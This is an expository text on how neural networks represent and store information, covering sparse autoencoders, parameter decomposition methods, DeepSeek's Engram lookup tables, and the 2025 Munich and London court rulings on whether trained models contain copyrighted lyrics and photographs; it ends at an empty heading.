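A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes activations using a few directions from a large collection, called a dictionary. For each list of activations h, it computes an amount aᵢ, zero or positive, for every direction dᵢ. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the amounts, to minimise

‖h − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

averaged over a great many recorded activations. The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The first term is the error of the description, and the second is a penalty for using many directions or large amounts. The number λ sets the balance between them. A transcoder has nearly the same objective, but it computes the amounts from what goes into a feed-forward layer and tries to match what comes out. Lindsey and colleagues built their replacement model for Claude from transcoders.

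A sparse autoencoder trained on the toy network's two activations should find the five arrows of the pentagon. Because amounts can't be negative, a dictionary with only right, left, up and down would need all four directions to describe every point in the plane. Feature 2 alone would then take amounts of 0.37 and 1.14, a total of 1.51. With its own direction of length 1, it would take only 1.2, so the penalty favours giving each feature its own direction.

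For a given input, the amounts of each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary show which features the network is representing on that run. The dictionary stays the same from run to run, but it summarises recorded activations and doesn't show which weights produced them. Goodfire, which develops the rival approach, makes this objection in its *Paper Summary*. A transcoder goes further because its own weights turn inputs into outputs. However, those weights imitate the network's and may reach the same result in a different way.

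### Components that add up to the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights directly. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes all of a network's weights as one long list θ and looks for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

Each component is as long as θ and can include weights from several layers. Any list of numbers can be split into a sum in endless ways, so Braun and colleagues make three demands, each with its own term in the training objective:

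1. The components must add up to the original weights. The objective penalises the squared difference.
2. The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. The method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, adds up only the few that contribute most, and runs the network with those weights. Training reduces the difference between this output and the original one.
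3. Each component should be simple. The objective penalises components that involve more layers than necessary or whose tables have a higher rank than necessary (the simplest have rank one, like the table that ROME adds).

In the toy network, the best decomposition gives each feature its own column. The component for feature 2 is the table W with every number except 0.37 and 1.14 set to zero. It has rank one, and the five such components add up to W. If only feature 2 is present, the other four components multiply zeros and could be deleted without changing the activations. Feature 2's component contains the sparse autoencoder's direction and also specifies which input produces it. APD found five components with almost exactly the right directions, but they were about 11% too small, and the method needed careful adjustment to find them.

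Braun and colleagues extend this idea to the knowledge a network holds between runs. Suppose a network has stored "The sky is blue", perhaps using units scattered over several layers. They contend that a single list of weights, one component in the sum, would implement this knowledge. Removing that component should change the output on inputs that require the fact and on no others, much as if Henry forgot only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. APD was practical only for toy networks, partly because every component took up as much memory as the whole network.

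### Scaling components down at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) presented SPD, a method that needs less computation. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, v and u. Given an input x, it adds (v·x)u to the matrix's output, so v determines what it responds to and u determines what it adds. For a 768-by-768 matrix, describing one subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for a full matrix. A mechanism that needs a higher rank or several layers is a group of subcomponents that the network uses together.

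APD also required setting in advance how many components an input should use. SPD instead trains small networks to predict the importance g of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, so less important subcomponents can be reduced further, and the output should stay the same. Another term in the objective pushes the importances as low as possible.

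Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* why switching off everything unimportant at once is too weak a test. Someone could invent a separate component for each training text, tuned to give the right output for that text when all the others are off. These components would pass the test without revealing anything about how the network works. Leaving the other components partly on would expose the problem, because their made-up contributions would spoil the output.

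On the toy network, SPD recovered the five columns with almost no error in direction or size. The researchers then inserted an extra layer between W and Wᵀ that passes on the two activations unchanged. SPD split this layer into two subcomponents that were nearly always needed together, so the layer counts as one mechanism. A transcoder trained on the same layer could reasonably find five features, or more with a larger dictionary. For example, if features 1 and 2 often occur together, describing them separately takes a total amount of 2.4, while a special direction for the pair takes 1.94. The objective rewards adding that direction even though the layer does nothing special for the pair.

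### A language model in ten thousand parts

The 2026 paper introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. VPD differs from SPD in two main ways. Random sampling rarely finds the most damaging combination of removals, so VPD also searches for combinations that change the output as much as possible and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. It also adds a penalty for subcomponents that are needed often, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms are each needed on 100 different inputs, the penalty for keeping them separate is 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332. The penalty for merging them is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530.

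VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. To see how much of the model these subcomponents capture, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well it predicted text when they left different sets switched on. They also compared each result with earlier stages of the model's own training:

| What is switched on | Prediction error | Share of training at which the original did equally well |
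|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The selected subcomponents therefore account for most of the model's performance, but they lose improvements that took nearly nine-tenths of the training to achieve. The result also has limited resistance to deliberate attack. On a scale where identical predictions score 0 and deleting all the tables of weights scores about 67, a 20-step search for damaging combinations reached 0.8, and a 320-step search reached 40. Some subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant can evidently still do a lot of harm in the right combination. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete resistance is neither necessary nor desirable, because a search can also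 exploit tiny accidental effects, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

In their example, "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "lost". With only six subcomponents on, the probability rose to 0.90. Four of them carry something like femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. But with the remaining subcomponents at the most damaging settings found by a search, the probability fell below 0.0005. An account that held up better needed 150 subcomponents. The six can produce "her" by themselves, but the full model needs others to suppress competing answers. For "The prince lost his crown", the corresponding six were less specific to men, and using them on the princess sentence produced "his". This suggests that the model assumes a man unless something indicates otherwise.

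Another subcomponent responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues left its v unchanged and replaced its u with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary training of a small add-on with 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers also say they picked a favourable case for their edit. The edit shows that v picks out emoticons fairly reliably. As with edits to facts, it doesn't show that the model's original knowledge of emoticons was in this subcomponent, and at least five others in the same table also respond to emoticons.

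### Weights that mean nothing

Even a perfect list of features would not make the weights between them easy to interpret. In the toy network, WᵀW connects feature 1 to feature 2 with a strength of 0.44, although nothing in training linked them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a real transformer with one layer, small enough to examine in detail.

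The model has 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and everything it computes passes through lists of 256 numbers. Turner and colleagues rewrote it as a set of direct connections, which they call virtual weights, between tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and scores for the next token. For example, the virtual weight from "IN" to a possible next token comes from multiplying the list for "IN" by the list that gives that token its score. This produced about 331 million virtual weights. They can't all be independent, because they come from the 2.9 million original weights and a transcoder.

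In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The strongest connection from the token "IN" on the direct path is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The direct path as a whole gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the feed-forward path to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" becomes the most likely token when the model adds their contributions.

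Turner and colleagues therefore measured two things for a virtual weight. Its helpfulness is how much the model's error rises on average if they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the predictions at all. For a weight that adds a to the score of a single token with probability p, the estimate for one position is

½ a² p(1 − p).

A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105, more than 200 times as much. A large weight can therefore be almost irrelevant if its target token is never plausible when the weight acts. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect was harmful.

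Some weights make sense without any context. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its strongest connections to pieces of Chinese characters. Another feature was active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Attention contributed nearly opposite amounts from the same positions, so the two contributions mostly cancelled to a constant. The important weights were negative ones that kept the feature inactive on other kinds of whitespace.

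Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01, from a little over 3. But about 100 million virtual weights remained, and in a sample of the virtual weights, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, which would still be 8 million weights, more than the original model has. They conclude that tokens and transcoder features are probably not the best units for reading this model, and that a better way of choosing which weights to remove would make little difference. They expect similar interference between the components of APD and VPD, because components in different layers also act on one another through the same short lists.

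### What counts as a feature

A larger dictionary usually yields more features. It tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting, and the training objective doesn't determine which dictionary size is right. This makes it hard to say that a network has a definite set of features for a sparse autoencoder to discover. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the dictionary size of their language model's transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use rose almost in proportion. When they varied VPD's capacity eightfold, however, it ended up with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents each time, counted somewhat differently from the figure above.

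Supporters of parameter decomposition hope to define features by the mechanisms that use them. In the toy network's extra layer, this gives one mechanism, whereas a dictionary could list five features or fifty. The stable count supports this approach, but it doesn't show that the subcomponents are the right ones. APD and SPD gave different results for a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 units. APD split the second table of weights into about 100 components, roughly one for each function. In SPD's decomposition, the network used the whole table as one block. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's result is correct and that APD had a poor setting for how many components to allow. Although they had designed the task, they had been unsure which result to expect.

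The claim that a fact corresponds to one component in a sum, sometimes called weight linearity, may also be false. The effects of components don't add up the way their weights do. Suppose a unit outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. If one component sends it 3 and another sends it −2, its activation is 1, but on their own the components would produce 3 and 0. In attention, the model multiplies queries by keys, so what a query component does depends on which key components are active. One layer of the VPD model has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, or 720 possible pairs. A network might also store different facts as different combinations of the same components. This would be compatible with needing only 205 of 10,000 components at a time, because there are vastly more ways to choose 205 of them than there are facts to store. Removing any one component would then damage many facts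 a little, as Ramsey and colleagues expected of their network.

The evidence so far doesn't rule this out. Goodfire gives "Paris is the capital of France" as an example of knowledge that should be removable, but the subcomponents its researchers describe in detail deal with pronouns, brackets, emoticons and the like. As of May 2026, the largest language model they had decomposed this way had 67 million weights, and the largest models have some 15,000 times as many. By contrast, researchers have already used transcoders on a commercial model.

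A direct comparison on the small model was inconclusive. With the usual training for each method, VPD predicted text better than transcoders that used the same number of parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective, although VPD then did better when both were tested on a different objective.

### Results that would favour one side

The best evidence for parameter decomposition would come from a model that has learned many facts. Researchers would identify a small group of components for one fact, predict which answers would change without them, and remove them. If the model could no longer give that fact however the question was phrased, but kept similar facts and its general abilities, the components would be good candidates for what it holds between runs. Repeating the decomposition from different random starts should give the same group. Such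 a result would also reveal the hidden system of separate items that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument.

Dictionaries of activation features would look better than weight decomposition if larger models needed so many weight components for each input, or combined them in so many ways, that listing the components explained little. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes would also have to agree on a core set of features, and changing those features would have to alter the output as predicted, even on kinds of text the dictionary wasn't trained on. Researchers could then describe with some confidence what a network represents on each run, even if its weights had no natural parts.

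## A language model given a lookup table for common phrases

A language model can take six layers to work out whom the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reproduce an example from earlier work, in which researchers took a model's activations at the last token, "Wales", and had descriptions of them generated automatically:

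| Layer | Description of the activations at "Wales" |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or by queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The phrase always refers to the same person, so the model repeats the same work each time it reads it. Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and DeepSeek call this "an expensive runtime reconstruction of a static lookup table". A transformer has an embedding for every token but none for phrases, so the researchers added a table of phrases in a module called Engram, after the neuroscientists' term. (The ACL 2026 version calls it Deep Sparse Embedding.) They could then measure whether a network does better when it stores something it would otherwise compute.

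### Finding the row

At each position in a text, the module does the following:

1. It replaces each token with a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This reduces a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. At the end of "Space Needle", these are "Need", "le" and "Space", "Need", "le".
3. It turns each of these sequences into row numbers with a hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic. There are eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, so the module reads 16 rows.
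4. It joins the 16 rows end to end into one list of numbers, e.

The module needs hashing because 99,000 token forms can make nearly ten billion pairs and almost a thousand trillion triples, far too many for each to have its own row. Different phrases therefore sometimes share a row, which programmers call a collision. Suppose the three tokens of "Space Needle" have the numbers 4, 9 and 2. One hash function multiplies them by 3, 5 and 7, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. The sum is 71, so the phrase gets row 5. A phrase with the numbers 1, 3 and 6 gives 60, which also leads to row 5. But if a second function multiplies by 2, 1 and 4 and divides by 13, the two phrases get rows 12 and 3. Their joined lists then differ even though they have one row in common. (Engram's functions combine the numbers in a slightly different way.)

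The rows contain numbers set by training, not text. The module reads 16 rows however large the table is. Because the tokens alone determine which rows it reads, the table can be kept in ordinary memory, outside the expensive chips that run the network, and the rows can be fetched while the first layer is still running. In a test with a table of 100 billion weights, this slowed the model by at most 2.8%. A feed-forward layer's values couldn't be fetched early in this way, because the layer's choice of values depends on the activations.

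### The same entry in every context

The module then decides how much of the entry to let in. It multiplies e by two tables of weights to get a key k and a value v, and computes a gate α between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(h)·norm(k) / √d).

Here h is the list of activations at the current position and d is its length. The function "norm" rescales a list so that its numbers have a typical size of 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The module takes αv, mixes in neighbouring positions in a small further step, and adds the result to the running sum.

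Suppose d is 4 and both rescaled lists are (1, 1, −1, −1). The products add up to 4, dividing by √4 gives 2, and the gate is 0.88. If a different context had changed h so that its rescaled list was (−1, −1, 1, 1), the gate would be 0.12. The entry e, and therefore k and v, would stay the same.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the gate varies in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram tables. For one row that the model reads for "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason", which corresponds to gates roughly 7.5 times as large.

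A gate can strengthen or weaken an entry, but it can't select part of one. "The Amazon" may mean a river or a company, and if training has put information about both into the entry, later layers have to separate them. The table also couldn't have identified Diana on its own, because the last three tokens at "Wales" are "Princess", "of" and "Wales", and other women have held that title. At best, the entry could supply something like the description from layer 5, and attention would still have to bring in "Diana" from earlier in the sentence.

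### Dividing up the spare weights

Many large models have several small feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. The weights of the unused experts take up memory but require no computation. Cheng and colleagues asked how many of these weights would be more useful in a table of phrases. They trained models that divided the weights differently between the experts and the table, keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token the same.

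The prediction error followed a U-shaped curve as the table's share of the spare weights grew. For models with 9.9 billion weights, it fell from 1.7248 with all the spare weights in experts to 1.7109 with about 20% of them in the table. It then rose, and with about 60% in the table the model did roughly as well as with no table. Models with 5.7 billion weights gave a similar curve, and at both sizes the best share for the table was 20% to 25%.

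The reduction of 0.0139 is small, meaning that the model gives the correct next token about 1.4% more probability on average. But it required no additional weights or computation, and replacing more than half of a model's experts with a table apparently doesn't make the model worse. Cheng and colleagues explain the curve by saying that a model without a table wastes computation on fixed phrases, while one with too large a table has too few experts for whatever depends on context. The second claim is plausible, since a table entry can depend only on the last three tokens. However, the two model sizes are close together, and both models had ten times as many weights as they used for a token, so the best split between experts and table could be different for other designs.

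When the researchers added a table to a model without removing any experts, so that storage didn't replace computation, they found no such limit. As they increased the table from about 260,000 rows to 10 million, the error fell by a similar amount each time they multiplied the number of rows by the same factor.

In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best in layer 2. In layer 1, the activations don't yet contain information from earlier words, so the gate has little context to use. By later layers, the model has already done much of the computation that the table could have saved. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 worked slightly better than putting it all in layer 2.

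### Two models of the same size

Cheng and colleagues then trained two larger models, each with 26.7 billion weights, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from in most layers. The other had 55, and the weights saved went into a lookup table of 5.7 billion weights. Both models used 3.8 billion weights per token.

| Test | Experts only | With table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
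| PopQA (questions about little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
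| CCPM (matching classical Chinese poetry) | 79.6 | 87.1 | +7.5 |

The researchers had expected the table to help with knowledge and were surprised that it helped even more with reasoning. The pattern is less clear than that, because the largest gain was on poetry and the gain in mathematics was smaller than the one on exam questions. Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. For example, the model with the table solved five more of the 164 problems in HumanEval. The table helped least with plain questions of fact, where a memory might seem most useful.

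Their explanation is that, with the table, the early layers don't have to assemble phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. In the first of two tests of this, they turned the running sum after each layer into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the model's final prediction. With the table, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final one.

Second, Cheng and colleagues compared the layers of the two models. Their measure is high when names with similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other. Layer 5 of the model with the table most closely matched roughly layer 12 of the model without it. They conclude that adding the table is functionally equivalent to making the network deeper. But they made this comparison at the last token of names, where a table of phrases should help most, and similar activations don't show that the layers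 do the same work. Showing that the saved layers are responsible for the better reasoning would require interfering with those layers and seeing whether the advantage disappears.

The table also helped with long texts. On a test of finding the answers to several questions hidden in a long text, the model with the table scored 97.0 and the model without it scored 84.2, although the researchers had chosen a stage of training at which the two predicted text equally well. This fits their suggestion that attention has more capacity for distant words when it doesn't have to combine neighbouring ones. On the simplest version of the test, with only one item to find, the model with the table scored slightly lower, 97.6 against 100.

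### Switching the table off

To find out what the model uses the table for, Cheng and colleagues set the table's output to zero without retraining the model, then measured how much of its original score the model kept on 20 tests. In the first version of their paper, they report that it kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text provided contains the answer, but only 29% on TriviaQA. They call the table the primary repository of the model's knowledge.

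The table changed where the model stored facts more than how many it stored. Keeping 29% of 50.7 leaves a score of about 15, but the model that never had a table scored 48.8. A network trained without a table evidently stores most of the same facts elsewhere in its weights.

Switching off part of a trained network can also damage abilities that don't reside in that part. The score on MATH fell to 36% of its original value, a larger drop than on PopQA, though it is implausible that the table contained the model's mathematics. The later layers always received the table's output during training, so removing it gives them activations unlike any they were trained on. Cheng and colleagues mention this problem and therefore rely mainly on the contrast between facts and reading comprehension.

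Chen and colleagues found the same dependence in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose tables take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model. Setting the tables to zero lowered its PopQA score by 36.8 points, from about 52. The model still gave well-formed answers, but the facts were wrong.

They also found that the model relies on its tables most for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one of the gates was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". They then estimated how much an error in each row would disturb the running sum. For token-pair lookups in the first table, rows that appeared more than 1,000 times in a large sample of text accounted for 32% of lookups but only 3.8% of the estimated disturbance. Rows that never appeared in the sample accounted for 14% of lookups and 23% of the disturbance. Cheng and colleagues had illustrated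 the gate with famous names and stock phrases such as "By the way", but they had picked the gates that best matched such patterns.

When Chen and colleagues compressed the table from eight bits per number to about one, the model's answer changed from "Anthony Burgess", which was correct, to "Ellen Gilchrist", another fiction writer. As with people's memories, the less precise record still led to an answer of the right kind. Accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter.

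A table of phrases can matter a great deal for recalling facts, but this doesn't show that the row for "Pianoplayers" contains the name of the novel's author. The row is the same whether the question is about the author, the publisher or the plot, and it might only help later layers recognise the novel and add its author from their own weights. Someone could test this by swapping the rows of two novels and checking whether the model swaps their authors too.

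### Other tables, and one that a model ignored

Engram is one of several ways to give a network a larger memory without much more computation. Cheng and colleagues compared it with OverEncoding, which averages entries for phrases into the embeddings at the start of the network. Both improved with larger tables, but Engram gained much more from a table of the same size. In other designs, such as product-key memory, the network uses its activations to choose which entries to read. The choice can depend on the meaning of a whole passage, but the computer can't fetch the entries in advance. Systems such as RETRO search a collection of documents and give the network the passages they find. Because these systems store text, an engineer can correct a fact by editing a document, whereas changing a fact in Engram's rows would mean changing trained numbers.

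Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a table much like Engram's, according to Chen and colleagues. Use in released models suggests that developers find such tables worthwhile, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The controlled comparisons come from Engram's own developers, who used one family of networks. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) reports that smaller modules, with 0.8 billion weights, are also useful. Part of its evidence comes from switching the module off after training. This shows that the network has come to depend on the module, but not how well it would have done if it had been trained without one.

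Vollmer (2026), working alone, got the opposite result with two language models trained with tables of this kind, reported in *Think Twice*. In both models, the gates closed during training. Deleting a table of 1.77 billion weights from the larger model changed its prediction error by less than 0.001, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found an improvement of 0.04 with a table of about the same size.

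The reason may be that most of Vollmer's layers are Mamba-2 layers, which include a step that combines each token with the three before it. If the network can already assemble short phrases with little computation, it has less to gain from looking them up. Vollmer also discovered that, because of a programming error, the training method he had chosen never ran. He warns that all his conclusions about the design depend on the method that ran instead. He removed the tables before releasing the models.

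## Songs and photographs inside trained models: what the courts had to decide

In November 2025 two European courts ruled, a week apart, on whether trained models contained the works they had learned from. A court in Munich found that OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. The High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, stored none of the photographs of the picture agency Getty Images. Copying a protected work usually requires the owner's permission, so a developer may need a licence if the model itself counts as a copy.

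### Nine lyrics and a riddle

The claimant in Munich was GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. According to the Munich Regional Court's judgment (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions about nine well-known songs, such as "What are the lyrics to [title]?" and "What is the chorus?". The chatbot, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, did not search the web and answered with clearly recognisable lyrics that had some wrong words.

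Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, but OpenAI denied that they were in the models. It argued that a model's weights reflect relations among all the words it was trained on, that the probability of a given sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt, and that nobody could point to data in the model that embodied the lyrics. It also accused GEMA of provoking the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and telling some versions of the chatbot that they were experts on song lyrics.

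To show that a user can provoke an output, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. One asked for a synonym for "without breath", and another asked for six times six. A third asked for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, Neuer, which is also a German word for "new". Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's own prompts were nothing like it.

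The accounting test attributes to storage whatever the cue and general knowledge can't supply, and it explains the difference. Someone who had never heard either song could solve OpenAI's riddle, so the model's answer to it isn't evidence of what the model stored. A question that only names a song supplies very little. Suppose a lyric has 250 words, and someone who knows German and pop music, but not this song, would need 2 bits per word to pin it down, which is a low guess. The lyric then takes 500 bits, of which a title of a few words might supply 30. Repeated attempts add little, because picking the best of N answers supplies at most about log₂ N bits, or 10 bits for a thousand attempts. Telling the chatbot that it is an expert supplies none of the words. Even if the answers got a fifth of the words wrong, hundreds of bits must have come from the weights.

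### What German law counts as a copy

In German case law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The court held that the models met this definition because anyone could use a chatbot to display the lyrics. It compared the models to an MP3 file, which leaves out much of the original sound, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters information about the picture. It did not require a separate record of each lyric, and it left open how memorisation works in detail. It also considered it irrelevant whether people say that a model stores its training data or "reflects" what it has learned.

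OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because these copies serve no further analysis. It added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's answers, although responsibility might pass to a user who provokes an output.

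The court overstated the evidence when it wrote that the models had taken in the lyrics completely. The answers GEMA presented are strong evidence that the models kept a large part of each lyric, but weaker evidence that they kept every word, because the answers had altered wording.

### Statistical relations and copies

The court cites *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025) by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann. They argue from US law, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work from the model. They argue that such a model is a copy of the work in the same way as a disk that needs a player. In their view,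 the copy exists before anyone writes a prompt, and the prompt only extracts it. Their argument doesn't apply to works that a model learned from without memorising them.

OpenAI replies that models learn statistical relations and keep no copies, a position it repeated when it appealed, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Models do learn statistical relations, but that doesn't show that they keep no copies. The weights of the four-unit Hopfield network held only relations between pairs of units, yet the network returned its pattern exactly. OpenAI is right that the probabilities arise only with a prompt, but something lasting must explain why the model returns these words and not others, as with Locke's ideas in memory.

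A better reply is that being able to produce a work isn't enough to make something a copy of it. A piano can produce "Rasputin", but it doesn't contain the song. The pianist has to supply every note, much as OpenAI supplied every word in its riddle. A definition of memorisation therefore has to account for how much the user supplies, as the Munich court did when it distinguished simple prompts from the riddle.

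A guest post on a copyright blog, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that memorisation comes from representations spread across the model, which interact with its general command of language. It argues that a model that might reproduce a work doesn't necessarily store it in a legally relevant sense. The estimate of 2 bits per word already allows for the help the model gets from its general knowledge of German. The post also mentions the estimate by Morris and colleagues that a model can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. One weight therefore can't hold a lyric, but 500 bits need only the capacity of about 140 weights, and GPT-4 has many billions.

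The post's other objection is that the court relied on short fragments, such as a 25-word chorus. At 2 bits per word, the chance of producing such a chorus by luck is about one in 10¹⁵. So even a short fragment shows that the model kept something, though not that it kept the rest of the song. The law also may not protect every short fragment.

### Getty's photographs

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has an image that fits the user's description. Its developer, Stability AI, didn't deny using Getty's photographs in training. But by the time the High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty had dropped the two claims that would have tested the copying most directly. Copying infringes British copyright only if it takes place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim over training because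 Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had been done on servers abroad. Getty also dropped its claim that some generated images copied its photographs, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts used to generate them.

Getty's remaining claim was about importing the finished model. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which includes any article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights involved copying, and that this was enough to make the model an infringing copy. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty didn't claim that the model was a copy of Getty's photographs or stored any of them.

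The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article could be intangible, like a downloadable model. But she held that an article must contain a copy at some point to be an infringing copy. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her finding that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) also quotes her as saying that the copying during development was irrelevant to this question.

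Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with Getty's watermarks. Those watermarks show that the model had kept something from Getty's photographs. If the user's description didn't mention a watermark, the information about its shape must have come from the weights. But the same watermark appears on so many photographs that the model could learn it as a typical feature of agency pictures without keeping any single photograph.

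### Why both courts could be right

The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, although one court said that a model contains works and the other said that a model doesn't. They concern different models, and a language model may contain nine lyrics even if an image model contains no photographs. The evidence also differed. GEMA presented the chatbot's answers next to the original lyrics, whereas Getty didn't claim that its photographs were in the model, so the High Court never had to weigh evidence of near-identical images. The courts also considered different legal questions. The Munich court asked whether a work was fixed in the model in a way that let people perceive it, while the High Court asked whether an article that stores no copy could still be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it.

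The courts disagree about what "patterns" implies. The High Court treated learned patterns as an alternative to stored works, while the Munich court thought a model could contain a lyric in the form of patterns. If someone brought a case in London with evidence like GEMA's, the High Court's description of the weights wouldn't resolve it, because a lyric that a model can reproduce is also a pattern it has learned.

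Both cases went to appeal. On 16 December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing in 2026. OpenAI's appeal in the German case was still undecided at the end of July 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*. The European Union's highest court may also affect that case. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, though the suggestion concerns the chatbot's answers, not its weights.

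On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, whose model generates music. That ruling isn't final either. According to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, GEMA had entered the original lyrics, style and title of songs such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court still found the compositions in the output and held that the model contained them. Suno had argued that the prompts narrowed the possibilities and that the model generated the rest from learned patterns.

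This case is harder for the accounting test than the first one. Lyrics supply part of a song's rhythm, since each syllable needs a note and stressed syllables usually fall on strong beats. They constrain pitch much less. If each of 30 notes has two plausible pitches, the melody takes 30 bits to specify, and a guess would be right about once in a billion tries. But listeners can recognise a song despite several wrong notes, so the test needs an estimate of how many melodies they would recognise as that song, as well as how unlikely the original is.

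### How much researchers have recovered

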